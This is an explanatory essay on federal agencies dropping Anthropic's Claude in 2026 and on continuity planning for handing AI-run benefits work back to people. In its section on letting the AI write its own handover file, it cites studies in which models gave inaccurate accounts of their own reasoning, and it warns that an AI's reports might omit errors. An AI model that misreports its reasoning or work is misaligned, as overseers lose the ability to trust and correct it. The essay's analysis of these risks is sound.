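Agencies publish yearly inventories of how they use AI. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* reviewed the 2025 inventories of 20 agencies and found that roughly half mentioned Claude or Anthropic. The share using Claude was almost certainly higher, because the inventories exclude the Defense Department, national security uses and most research, and some agencies don't name the model behind a tool. The Treasury did not list Claude, although about 100 of its engineers were writing code with it.

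The table combines FedScoop's findings with the court record, the reports in Daily Sabah and The Hill, another FedScoop story (*Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*), and a NOTUS story (*HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude*).

| Agency | What Claude did | What the agency did |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Helped engineers write code | Moved them to OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini |
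| State | Summaries, drafts and translation in an internal chatbot, StateChat | Switched StateChat to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 |
| Health and Human Services (HHS) | General assistant for the whole workforce | Cut off access and pointed staff to ChatGPT and Gemini |
| Food and Drug Administration (part of HHS) | Study reviews and regulatory writing, through a chatbot called Elsa | Made Gemini the main model but kept both for a time |
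| Office of Personnel Management | Summaries, drafting and decision support, on trial | Blocked access and expected no effect on its functions |
| NASA | Document editing and explaining code, in a pilot chatbot | Ended at least some access |
| Veterans Affairs | Helped review possible cybersecurity incidents | Suspended its government version of Claude until further guidance |
| Energy | Coding help at a national laboratory, on trial | Reviewed its contracts; its nuclear security agency paused work that used Claude |

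In most of these cases, Claude assisted people who were still responsible for the result. A Treasury engineer who lost Claude could still write the program, though more slowly. The government's lawyers later relied on this point when they argued that the civilian agencies were "merely engaged in internal IT housekeeping, choosing amongst optional AI models". The judge rejected that as a legal defense, but it fairly describes much of the work.

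The military depended on Claude more heavily. It used Claude mainly to sift large numbers of intelligence reports, summarize them and find relevant information faster than a human analyst could, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Maven, the contractor Palantir's system for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, also contained prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool. A source told Reuters that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven (Air Force Times, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations with Anthropic, described a "whoa moment" when the department's leaders realized they might have no alternative supplier.

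### How the civilian agencies cut it off

HHS had given Claude to its employees only in December 2025. Less than an hour after Trump's post, the department's deputy chief AI officer told its AI leaders that access would end. An agency leader told The Hill that thousands of employees had a few hours to save their chats and coding projects, and that some lost their work. According to FedScoop, the officer had promised by email to preserve user history. Both accounts could be true if the department kept the records but employees could no longer open them.

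The following Monday the department asked its divisions' chief information officers to begin contingency planning for other systems that relied on Claude. It told them to focus on "understanding dependencies and identifying potential alternatives", and not to change anything yet. A business process analysis collects much the same information. Asking for it before changing those systems was sensible, but the department had already switched off the tool that most employees used.

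The State Department had an easier time because it had designed StateChat to work with several companies' models. A source who knew the system told FedScoop that this approach had proved right after the order. The approach resembles distribution in continuity planning, where a second team already does some of the work. NASA was less well placed because it was unclear whether its two chatbots, one of which was still being planned, had another model ready.

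Some agencies were slower to announce a decision. In mid-March an Energy Department spokesperson told The Hill that the department was reviewing all its contracts and uses of Anthropic's technology. But the court record shows that the department's National Nuclear Security Administration had already told its teams to pause any work it funded that used the company's AI, and had sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

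### Changing the model and relearning the work

A source close to Palantir, which hosts Claude on secure military networks, told Scientific American (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*) that removing one model and installing another was simple. Changing everything that people have built around the old model, including their habits, is slow. After months of use, they know which prompts work badly and which answers need checking.

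Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, studies automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on machines. She worried that the risk would be slightly higher early in the switch to a new model, while people were still learning how it failed. For example, an analyst who has found that the old model confuses towns with similar names will probably keep checking the towns, but may not notice if the new model drops dates.

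An office could put some of this knowledge into a desk manual, with tested prompts and a list of known errors. But much of it would be about one company's model, and the office would have to retest every entry after switching models. Notes on what a correct answer looks like would stay useful longer, and people doing the work by hand could use them too.

The Treasury's spokesman said its engineers had changed tools easily. At the Food and Drug Administration, however, an employee told NOTUS that the agency had spent a year training reviewers to write prompts, and that losing Claude would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts". The spokesman was defending the department's decision and the employee strongly preferred Claude, so neither was neutral. The difference is still plausible, because an engineer can run a program to see whether it works, while an expert may need hours to find a mistake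 in a summary of a drug study. The agency did at least give its reviewers an overlap, telling them in a notice on its internal website that both models were available for the moment and encouraging them to start exploring Gemini.

Military users also had to wait for security approval. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months, two to three times as long as Hegseth had allowed. Some Pentagon staff delayed the change because they were still using Claude to automate their tasks. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to delay as well, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle.

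### The deadline and the courts

The six months Hegseth allowed would have ended on 27 August. In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave the department 180 days in a memo. Her memo of 2 April restarted the 180 days, which moved the deadline to 29 September. The Air Force did not issue its own order until 21 May, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). In July its research laboratory told contractors to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove the products by 1 September.

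Even producing the report was difficult, because software companies build on each other's products and a customer may not know that a program relies on Claude. An agency that wanted to give the work back to people would face the same problem, because it cannot prepare staff to take over a task without knowing that an AI system performs it.

Davies would consider exemptions only for mission-critical activities with "no viable alternative", and the unit asking for one had to submit a plan to reduce the risk. The quoted phrase leaves open whether having staff do the work by hand would count as an alternative.

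Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March the *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026), issued by Rita Lin, a federal district judge in northern California, suspended both Trump's order and Hegseth's designation. The Pentagon did not have to keep Claude, because agencies could still change suppliers by lawful means. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticizing it and had denied the company due process. The government won on a few points. One was a claim against HHS and four other agencies, which failed because the record did not show that they had made a final decision to drop Claude.

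In September a federal appeals court in Washington backed the Pentagon in a related case. The court relied on a broad reading of a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*.

The White House and the Pentagon had increasingly disagreed about Anthropic for months. In May an industry source told The Hill that most providers dependent on one model were taking a "dual-track approach" until the situation became clearer (*White House, Pentagon drift apart on Anthropic fight*, 2026). FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reported that in early September Michael insisted Anthropic was still a designated risk, although the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had indicated that the company and Trump were "in tune".

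Civilian agencies had meanwhile begun to return to Anthropic. Lin's ruling cites news reports that NASA, which had ended some access to Claude around the end of February, began using Anthropic's newer Mythos model in about April. The General Services Administration had dropped Anthropic on the day of Trump's post. In October it offered agencies a 40 percent discount on Claude, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026).

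### The health department's plan to keep Claude

On 19 October 2026 HHS, which had cut off its employees' access to Claude within hours in February, announced that it intended to buy Claude without an open competition. An earlier deal, under which agencies paid $1 a year, was about to expire. The department wanted a "limited continuity of services award" to cover the gap until it could hold a competition, according to FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026). It argued that only Claude could meet its needs, including chat, drafting, summaries and data analysis. FedScoop later reported that the extension was for six months and that contracting experts questioned the agency's justification, which called the services "vital".

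Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, told FedScoop that the notice looked like an admission of dependence on Claude. Tillipman argued that if switching was too troublesome or expensive, the department had negotiated badly despite many warnings about becoming tied to one supplier. Tillipman also doubted that only one company could provide the listed services, because they seemed fairly general for a chatbot.

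The criticism is persuasive, particularly because in March the department had told employees to move their work to its other approved AI tools. If those tools were good enough then, the case for buying only Claude is weak. If they were not, some work presumably suffered in the spring, and describing what went wrong would have strengthened the department's case. The department may have built more of its work around Claude since then, but that would make it more dependent on a supplier it had already had to drop once.

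"Continuity" also means something different here than in a continuity plan. HHS wanted to keep the supplier, whereas a continuity plan would explain how employees could keep working without it. An agency that considers an AI service vital should know how long it could manage if the service stopped, and who would then do the drafting and analysis.

### Work that went back to people

The one clear report of staff taking back work from Claude comes from the Pentagon. An official told Reuters that in some cases employees were searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Microsoft Excel, a task Claude had previously done for them. The official considered the change wasteful. Reuters did not report how many people did this, how much longer it took or whether they made more mistakes.

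These employees had an easier task than most newcomers would. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude only since 2024, so many of the staff had probably done such searches themselves two years earlier. They still worked in the same offices and presumably knew what the data meant. Someone hired after ten years of automated analysis might know how to use Excel without knowing which question to ask.

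No public account of the removal mentions a handover file that helped people resume Claude's work. This is weak evidence that none existed, since reporters were mainly covering a political and legal fight. But officials used the documents that did become public for other purposes: setting deadlines, locating Claude in their systems and directing employees to other AI tools. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon remove Claude, but a supplier can mostly explain its own product, while it is the analysts who know why they would distrust a particular intelligence report.

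The phase-out gave the Pentagon a chance to find out how much of that knowledge its staff still had. While Claude was still running, a few analysts could have spent a week summarizing the same reports by hand, and their supervisors could have compared their speed and accuracy with Claude's. This small takeover exercise would have been much less disruptive than finding out after a sudden shutdown.

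## What a handover file for AI-run government work would need

FEMA's continuity forms already have a place for most of what people would need to take work back from an AI system. But planners normally fill in the forms by asking experienced staff, and after some years of AI operation there may be nobody left to ask. Planners would then have to get some entries from the system's settings and past decisions. A few entries that are easy for a human office, such as the number of people required, would become hard to fill in.

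Suppose that an AI system decides 6,000 claims a day for a federal hardship benefit. It reads each application, checks records held by employers and hospitals, approves or refuses the claim, and sends the letter. A trained person can decide 15 claims a day. The agency could reassign 80 employees from other jobs to the work.

### The continuity form, field by field

The table adapts the fields of the federal forms to this agency. All the entries in the right-hand column are invented.

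| Field | What to record when an AI does the work | Entry for the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | The law behind the function, and who may decide cases without the AI | Benefits statute; unsigned delegation to 80 examiners, ready for the director |
| Outputs and deadlines | Normal volume and standard, and a reduced service for people to deliver | 6,000 decisions a day; urgent claims within 2 working days, others within 30 |
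| Decision rules in force | Today's instructions, thresholds and settings in plain words, with worked cases | Rulebook of 1 December; 200 decided claims with reasons |
| Open cases | Each unfinished case, its next step and its due date | List of about 30,000 claims, copied every hour to a separate server |
| Exceptions | Cases the AI refers to people, known errors, temporary instructions | No address check for flooded counties until 31 January |
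| Outside contacts | A person at every body that exchanges data with the AI | Named staff at the wage-records office and the 40 largest hospitals |
| Access rights | Log-ins, licenses and signing powers for people | 80 reserve accounts, tested every month |
| Skills and numbers | Training, speed per person, and staff needed at each level of service | 400 examiners for all claims; 80 for urgent claims |

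The legal entry is easy to overlook because the statute stays the same when an AI takes over. The examiners' authority to decide claims came from their positions. If the agency has since abolished those positions, a newcomer could reach the right decision and still have no authority to issue it.

The decision rules are the hardest entry to write. The agency can copy the system's written instructions and numerical thresholds, but not the model's unwritten habits. Suppose the statute gives extra money to people who cannot "reasonably" travel to work, and the instructions only repeat that word. The AI may have been treating 90 minutes each way as the limit. A newcomer following the same instructions might choose 60 minutes, and two neighbors with identical journeys would get different answers depending on the week they applied. Analysts could discover the 90-minute habit by sorting past decisions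 by travel time. The worked cases should therefore come mainly from near such borderlines, where the written rule is least helpful.

A handover file goes out of date whenever somebody changes the AI system. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a budget office memo known as M-25-21, is the main federal policy on civilian agencies' use of AI. It defines a "significant modification" as a change that alters the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. An agency could update the handover file on the same day as any such change.

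The list of open cases has to be a data export, because no one can keep 30,000 entries current by hand. If the agency copied it once a night and the system failed just before the next copy, the list would show as open about 6,000 claims the AI had already decided, and staff might pay some of them twice. An hourly copy would cut that to about 250 if the system works around the clock. Staff must also be able to open the copy without the AI or the agency's main network, as Irish hospitals learned when they could not reach their own recovery instructions.

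The staff who hear appeals may be the best source for exceptions. M-25-21 requires agencies to give people affected by AI-enabled decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. An agency that does this properly still has some employees who decide claims on their merits. They could list the errors they most often correct. They would also be good candidates for the takeover team, though they mainly see refused claims and may have a poor sense of ordinary ones.

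Outside contacts can disappear without anyone noticing. If a hospital's computer has answered the AI's queries for three years, the clerk who used to take examiners' telephone calls may have left. FEMA suggests that agencies ask outside partners whether they have continuity plans. An agency that relies on AI should also ask whether each partner could answer questions from human staff, and how many a day. It should include the AI's supplier among these partners, since the supplier may be the one that has failed.

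The AI reaches the claims database through its own account, so the agency might have canceled its employees' licenses to save money. It may also have retired the screens where they entered decisions. Reserve accounts are useful only if people still have a working program to log in to.

### Which AI records survive

Federal records law requires agencies to keep some of this material. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* requires agencies' policies on AI records to help officials "and their successors in office" to act (reported in August in Graham, 2026, *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically create federal records*). Likely federal records include documentation of how AI platforms operate, code written for the agency, and outputs that staff save in an agency system and use for official business.

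Other useful material can lawfully disappear. Information held only on a supplier's platform may not count as a record until the agency captures and uses it. Agencies may also destroy "intermediary" records once they have created the record that follows. If an AI's working notes on a claim fall into that class, the decision letter could survive without the reasoning behind it. The guidance describes five common uses of AI, such as drafting and summarizing meetings, but deciding cases without a person is not among them. The National Archives may issue more guidance as new uses emerge. Until then, an agency that wants its successors to understand the AI's decisions would be wise to list the necessary logs in the handover file and assign them a retention period.

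### What 80 people could do

Planners in a human office can count the current staff. Here they have to calculate:

People needed = cases per day ÷ cases one person can decide per day

Full replacement would take 400 examiners, each deciding 15 of the 6,000 daily claims. The agency has 80, a fifth of that number. The table covers 21 working days, or about the 30 calendar days for which federal continuity plans must keep an essential function running. It assumes that a fifth of the claims, 1,200 a day, are urgent and that examiners decide those first.

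| Staff | Decided per day | Left waiting per day | All claims waiting after 21 days | Urgent claims waiting after 21 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 trained | 6,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 trained | 1,200 | 4,800 | 100,800 | 0 |
| 80 at half speed | 600 | 5,400 | 113,400 | 12,600 |

Trained staff can barely cover the urgent claims, and newcomers working at half speed cannot. With newcomers, the agency would fail people who may be unable to buy food, even though its total backlog would be only about an eighth larger than with trained staff. An official who tracked only the total backlog would miss most of the harm.

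Eighty is also an optimistic figure. If a tenth of the team is sick or on leave, the remaining 72 people decide 1,080 claims and leave 120 urgent ones undecided each day. Staff may also have to find the urgent claims themselves if the AI used to do the sorting. If a person needs two minutes to sort a claim, 6,000 claims take 200 hours, a full day's work for about 27 people, and the other 53 could decide only 795 claims. The agency could avoid most of this by adding a few yes-or-no questions to the application form, such as whether the applicant faces eviction within a week, so that ordinary software or a clerk could sort the answers.

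A good file might bring newcomers up to full speed sooner. In this example, doubling their speed would let them make 600 more urgent decisions a day. The file cannot make 80 people do the work of 400, but it can reduce the work. Suppose 2,400 of the daily claims are renewals and the law lets the director extend existing payments for three months. The remaining 3,600 claims would need 240 people. The extension would overpay some recipients, so the director should decide before an emergency how much overpayment is acceptable.

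Losing the AI permanently would be much harder to manage. If the agency needed 63 working days to hire and train another 320 examiners, about 302,000 claims would be waiting when they started. Its 400 examiners could then keep up with new claims, but they could clear the backlog only with overtime, simpler rules or more staff.

### Letting the AI write the file

An AI system could write much of its own handover file, in some respects better than a departing employee who is busy with a move. It could revise the file every night, cover every open claim and produce worked cases on request. While the system was still running, newcomers could question it as they would a predecessor during an overlap.

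A handover file might look complete but leave out what newcomers need most. For example, if the hospital link has been down since Tuesday and the AI has been deciding claims without medical records, newcomers need to know that on their first morning.

Models can also give inaccurate accounts of their reasons. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 percent. The equivalent in a benefits office would be an explanation that cited the claimant's income when the decision was based on a remark in an old case note.

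A second Anthropic study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one. The answer was right, and a person could use the school method successfully. But if a model's actual and stated methods give different results in unusual cases, as they might with the travel rule, a manual based on the stated method would mislead its readers.

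Both studies used models that companies have since replaced, so their percentages are weak evidence about a system bought in late 2026. The studies are still a good reason to check an AI's account of itself against another source.

An agency can check the facts in the AI's file fairly easily. People can write ordinary database queries, and run them without the AI, to count the open claims, the failed data links and the cases past their deadline. If the file lists 40 claims waiting for hospital records and the database shows 310, something is wrong with the file.

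To check the rules stated in the file, the agency could give experienced reviewers the file with 100 routine and 100 unusual past claims, hide the AI's decisions, and ask them to apply the rules as written. If they match the AI on 97 of the routine claims but only 60 of the unusual ones, the file leaves out or misstates rules for the unusual ones. Matching the AI does not prove that its decisions were lawful, and newcomers who follow an accurate file could repeat the AI's mistakes, so the reviewers should also mark any decision they think is wrong.

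### What the American rules require

M-25-21 applies its strictest requirements to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. It presumes that AI used this way to decide applications for critical federal benefits is high-impact. The invented agency would therefore need a plan to discontinue its system if the system performed badly, and would have to stop using it if proper safeguards were impossible.

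An agency can plan to discontinue an AI without planning how to continue its work. The memo's minimum practices include testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, operator training and human oversight, but no test of whether employees could do the job after a shutdown. Agencies must provide a fail-safe only when that is practicable and consistent with their existing practices. A fail-safe that stopped all decisions would prevent wrong refusals, but it would also leave 6,000 people a day without an answer.

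The impact assessment could provide the beginnings of a handover file. Before deployment, officials must compare the AI's expected benefits with the agency's existing process and consider the potential effects of not using AI. The people who do the work are usually still there at that point, so officials could attach the current procedures, speeds and error rates with very little extra effort.

An agency's chief AI officer may waive a safeguard that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An agency that had dismissed all its examiners could argue that switching off a faulty system would be such an impediment, so the more it depended on the system, the stronger its case for a waiver would be. The officer must certify the waiver every year and report it to the budget office within 30 days, which at least makes the dependence visible.

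Many systems are not subject to these requirements because agencies decide that they are not high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) describes how the Office of Personnel Management applied M-25-21 to recruitment in August. The office holds that AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data and the logic before adopting it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that, under this reading, a tool can strongly influence an outcome without being covered by the safeguards. He noted that several other agencies had used similar reasoning.

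The objection is sound, but the effect on takeover depends on what the official does. Officials keep much of the skill needed to work alone if they examine each applicant's evidence, but not if they quickly approve a screen of recommendations. M-25-21 allows an AI use to be classed as high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision.

Contract rules deal more directly with a supplier's departure. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), from the White House Office of Management and Budget, requires contract terms that reduce the risk of being tied to one supplier. These can include knowledge transfer by the supplier, portable data and models, and rights to code. Where practicable, agencies should also set criteria for ending their use of a system. Once they decide not to extend a contract, they should agree with the supplier on the format of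 the data, continuing access and a plan for any transfer.

These terms are meant mainly to let another supplier take over, but some would also help people do so. The same memo requires agencies to run their independent evaluations on test data they have defined themselves, and advises them to keep the data inaccessible to the supplier. A set of realistic claims with agreed answers would be equally useful for training examiners. Agencies may find it difficult to get such terms, since GAO lists obtaining data rights and monitoring performance among the long-standing challenges that affect AI purchases.

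OMB's later memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies so that contracts for language models would cover its "Unbiased AI Principles" and users could report outputs that broke them. The memo lapses two years after its issue unless the budget director decides otherwise. It did not replace M-25-21, which the personnel office was still applying in August 2026.

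### European rules on stopping and leaving

The European Union's AI Act has a clearer rule on stopping a system. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

Article 14 gives people control over the system but does not require anyone to be able to replace it. A supervisor at the invented agency who pressed the stop button would satisfy the article once the system stopped safely. The duties do not yet apply to the uses listed in the act's Annex III, which include assessing eligibility for public benefits. A July amendment moved the start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*,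 from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the same new date. Certain systems used by public authorities have until 2 August 2030, according to *AI Act update*, a guide from Luxembourg's industry federation, FEDIL.

The EU's rules for banks and insurers come closest to what a handover needs. *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), known as the Digital Operational Resilience Act, covers all kinds of computer services that financial firms buy. For services that support critical or important functions, firms must be able to leave a supplier without disrupting their business, breaking other rules or lowering the quality of service to clients. Article 28, as reproduced on the EU financial law website Springlex (2022), requires exit plans that are documented, "sufficiently tested" and periodically reviewed. Firms must also identify alternatives and plan how to move the services and data to another provider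 or back in-house.

A supporting regulation, Springlex's *Article 25 Testing of the ICT business continuity plans* (2024), is more specific about tests and requires firms to assess whether they can ensure the continuity of their critical functions. This is better than checking whether a plan exists or whether staff have read it.

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, expects firms to develop and test an exit strategy for each material outsourcing arrangement. The strategy must distinguish a planned exit from a "stressed" one, such as when the supplier becomes insolvent. The distinction would suit government AI well, because newcomers could question the system for months during a planned exit but would have only what the agency had copied beforehand in a stressed one.

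None of these financial rules binds an American benefits agency. When a firm brings a computer service in-house, it usually runs the service on its own machines, without clerks. An agency that borrowed the rules would therefore have to add a requirement that people do the work during the test.

### Running a takeover exercise

The benefits agency could test its handover file by having people use it to decide real claims for ten working days. That is long enough for them to get past the first morning's problems and show whether they are speeding up. The test should include a monthly deadline, if there is one.

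The participants should be the 80 people on the roster, or a random selection of them if the agency cannot spare them all. Volunteers would probably perform better than the agency could expect in an emergency. Anyone who has decided claims in the past year and the engineers who run the AI should either sit out or have their results reported separately. Observers should record problems but not help. The director should announce the month of the exercise but not the day, since a real failure would leave no time for revision.

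The agency sends 1,200 claims a day to the participants, including a normal share of urgent and difficult ones. For those claims, it switches off the AI's decisions, draft letters, rankings and searches, and any other chatbot that might answer the same questions, but leaves the claims database on. The AI keeps deciding the other 4,800 claims, so most applicants notice no change.

The AI also decides the same claims as the participants, who can't see its decisions. If the two decisions on a claim differ, an experienced reviewer examines it before the agency sends a letter, to protect the applicant from mistakes made during the exercise. If they differed on a tenth of the claims, eight reviewers would be needed to examine the resulting 120 claims a day.

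On one day in the second week, the agency should switch the AI off for all 6,000 claims. Participants would then have to find the urgent ones without help and explain the delay to callers. The other claims, about 4,800, would wait. If the AI could handle 7,500 claims a day, it would clear that backlog in a little over three days.

Managers should write down what counts as failure before they see any results. They might choose these limits:

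| What to measure | Failure |
|---|---|
| Log-ins and legal authority | Any participant unable to issue a decision 12 hours after the start |
| Urgent claims | Any that miss the two-day deadline in the second week |
| Speed | Fewer than 15 claims per person per day by the end |
| Quality | An error rate more than twice the AI's |
| Independence | Any claim that participants could decide only by asking the AI or its engineers |

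To measure quality, reviewers would read a random sample of decisions without knowing whether a person or the AI had made them. They cannot count every disagreement with the AI as a human error, because the AI may be wrong. With 500 decisions from each side, they would usually detect a rise in the error rate from 5 to 10 percent but would usually miss a rise from 5 to 7 percent. At 15 claims a day, one reviewer would need about 67 working days to read all 1,000 decisions, and eight reviewers would need just over eight.

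Observers should also record every question the file did not answer. If 30 people ask how to treat income from a lodger, the agency can add a paragraph about it to the file. People who understand the rule but still take an hour to apply it need practice, not a longer paragraph. A team that failed only on speed might still cover the most urgent half of its work, and the agency could put that lower figure in its continuity plan.

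The exercise would take 800 person-days of participants' time, plus time from reviewers and observers. Some of the participants' time would be productive, because they would decide up to 12,000 real claims. Their usual jobs would suffer for two weeks, which would help show what would happen in an emergency.

### Keeping people on live cases

The agency could instead have people decide a small share of claims all year. If each of the 80 did this one week in four, 20 would be working at any time and would decide 300 claims a day, or 5 percent of the total. Over a year of 220 working days, this would take 4,400 person-days, more than five times as many as the participants would spend on one exercise.

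In return for the extra cost, the team would get regular practice, learn of rule changes when they took effect, and know from experience what an ordinary claim looks like. If the claims were assigned at random, the agency could also compare human and AI decisions throughout the year. The arrangement resembles FEMA's distribution option, and Ireland's experience with paper records in 2021 supports it.

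With a rota, though, applicants whose claims go to people may wait longer, and some may get a different answer from the one the AI would have given. The agency would need a common deadline and an easy appeal. A rota also would not show whether all 80 people could log in on the same morning, or how they would sort 6,000 claims. A team on live cases would therefore still need an exercise, but two or three days might be enough.

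Some officials think agencies can no longer keep people this involved. Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Instead, AI tools would do the work "and then report back to us". Rojas would give the tools minimal privileges and let them run without a person only on well-analyzed, continuously monitored networks.

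At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, favored keeping humans in the loop and stressed that people remain responsible for the consequences of the tools they provide. Rojas's limits are reasonable protection against an AI that damages a network. But they would do little to detect a benefits system that wrongly refused people, and the system's own report might omit the errors.

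The resource argument is strongest against having someone check every decision. In the invented agency, at five minutes a claim, that would take 500 hours a day, or about 67 full-time employees. Keeping 80 people in practice would take the equivalent of 20 full-time employees. The two arrangements serve different purposes, and an agency that could not staff the first might still manage the second. If it could not spare even 20, it could train a smaller team for the most urgent claims and tell its leaders plainly how many others would wait. Hiring new people will not by itself preserve the older skills. Will also reports that new American diplomats now learn about the State Department's AI tools from the start of their training, so some may never do parts of the job without them.

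### Handing the work to a second AI

A second AI could take over all 6,000 claims, which no affordable human team could do. Most civilian agencies chose another company's model when they had to give up Claude in 2026. Switching to a second AI is probably the best response if a supplier goes bankrupt or raises its prices, provided the agency has prepared. The replacement needs security approval, access to the data and a trial on the agency's own test claims. Giving it a tenth of the live claims in normal times would keep those arrangements working and reveal differences between the two systems early.

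Newcomers would still need the handover file, because the second AI has the same trouble with unwritten rules. It might, for example, take "reasonably" to mean 45 minutes. Training it on the first system's decisions would make the two more consistent, but it would also learn any mistakes in those decisions, so agreement between them would be poor evidence that either was right.

A replacement model would also be useless in some of the situations when the agency needs a fallback. A court might rule that a person must decide each refusal, or a data center that both systems depend on might fail. The agency might also find that the first AI had been misreading medical evidence for a year and be unable to show that the replacement did any better. It would then need examiners who could read the evidence themselves, starting with the 1,200 urgent claims that arrived that morning.
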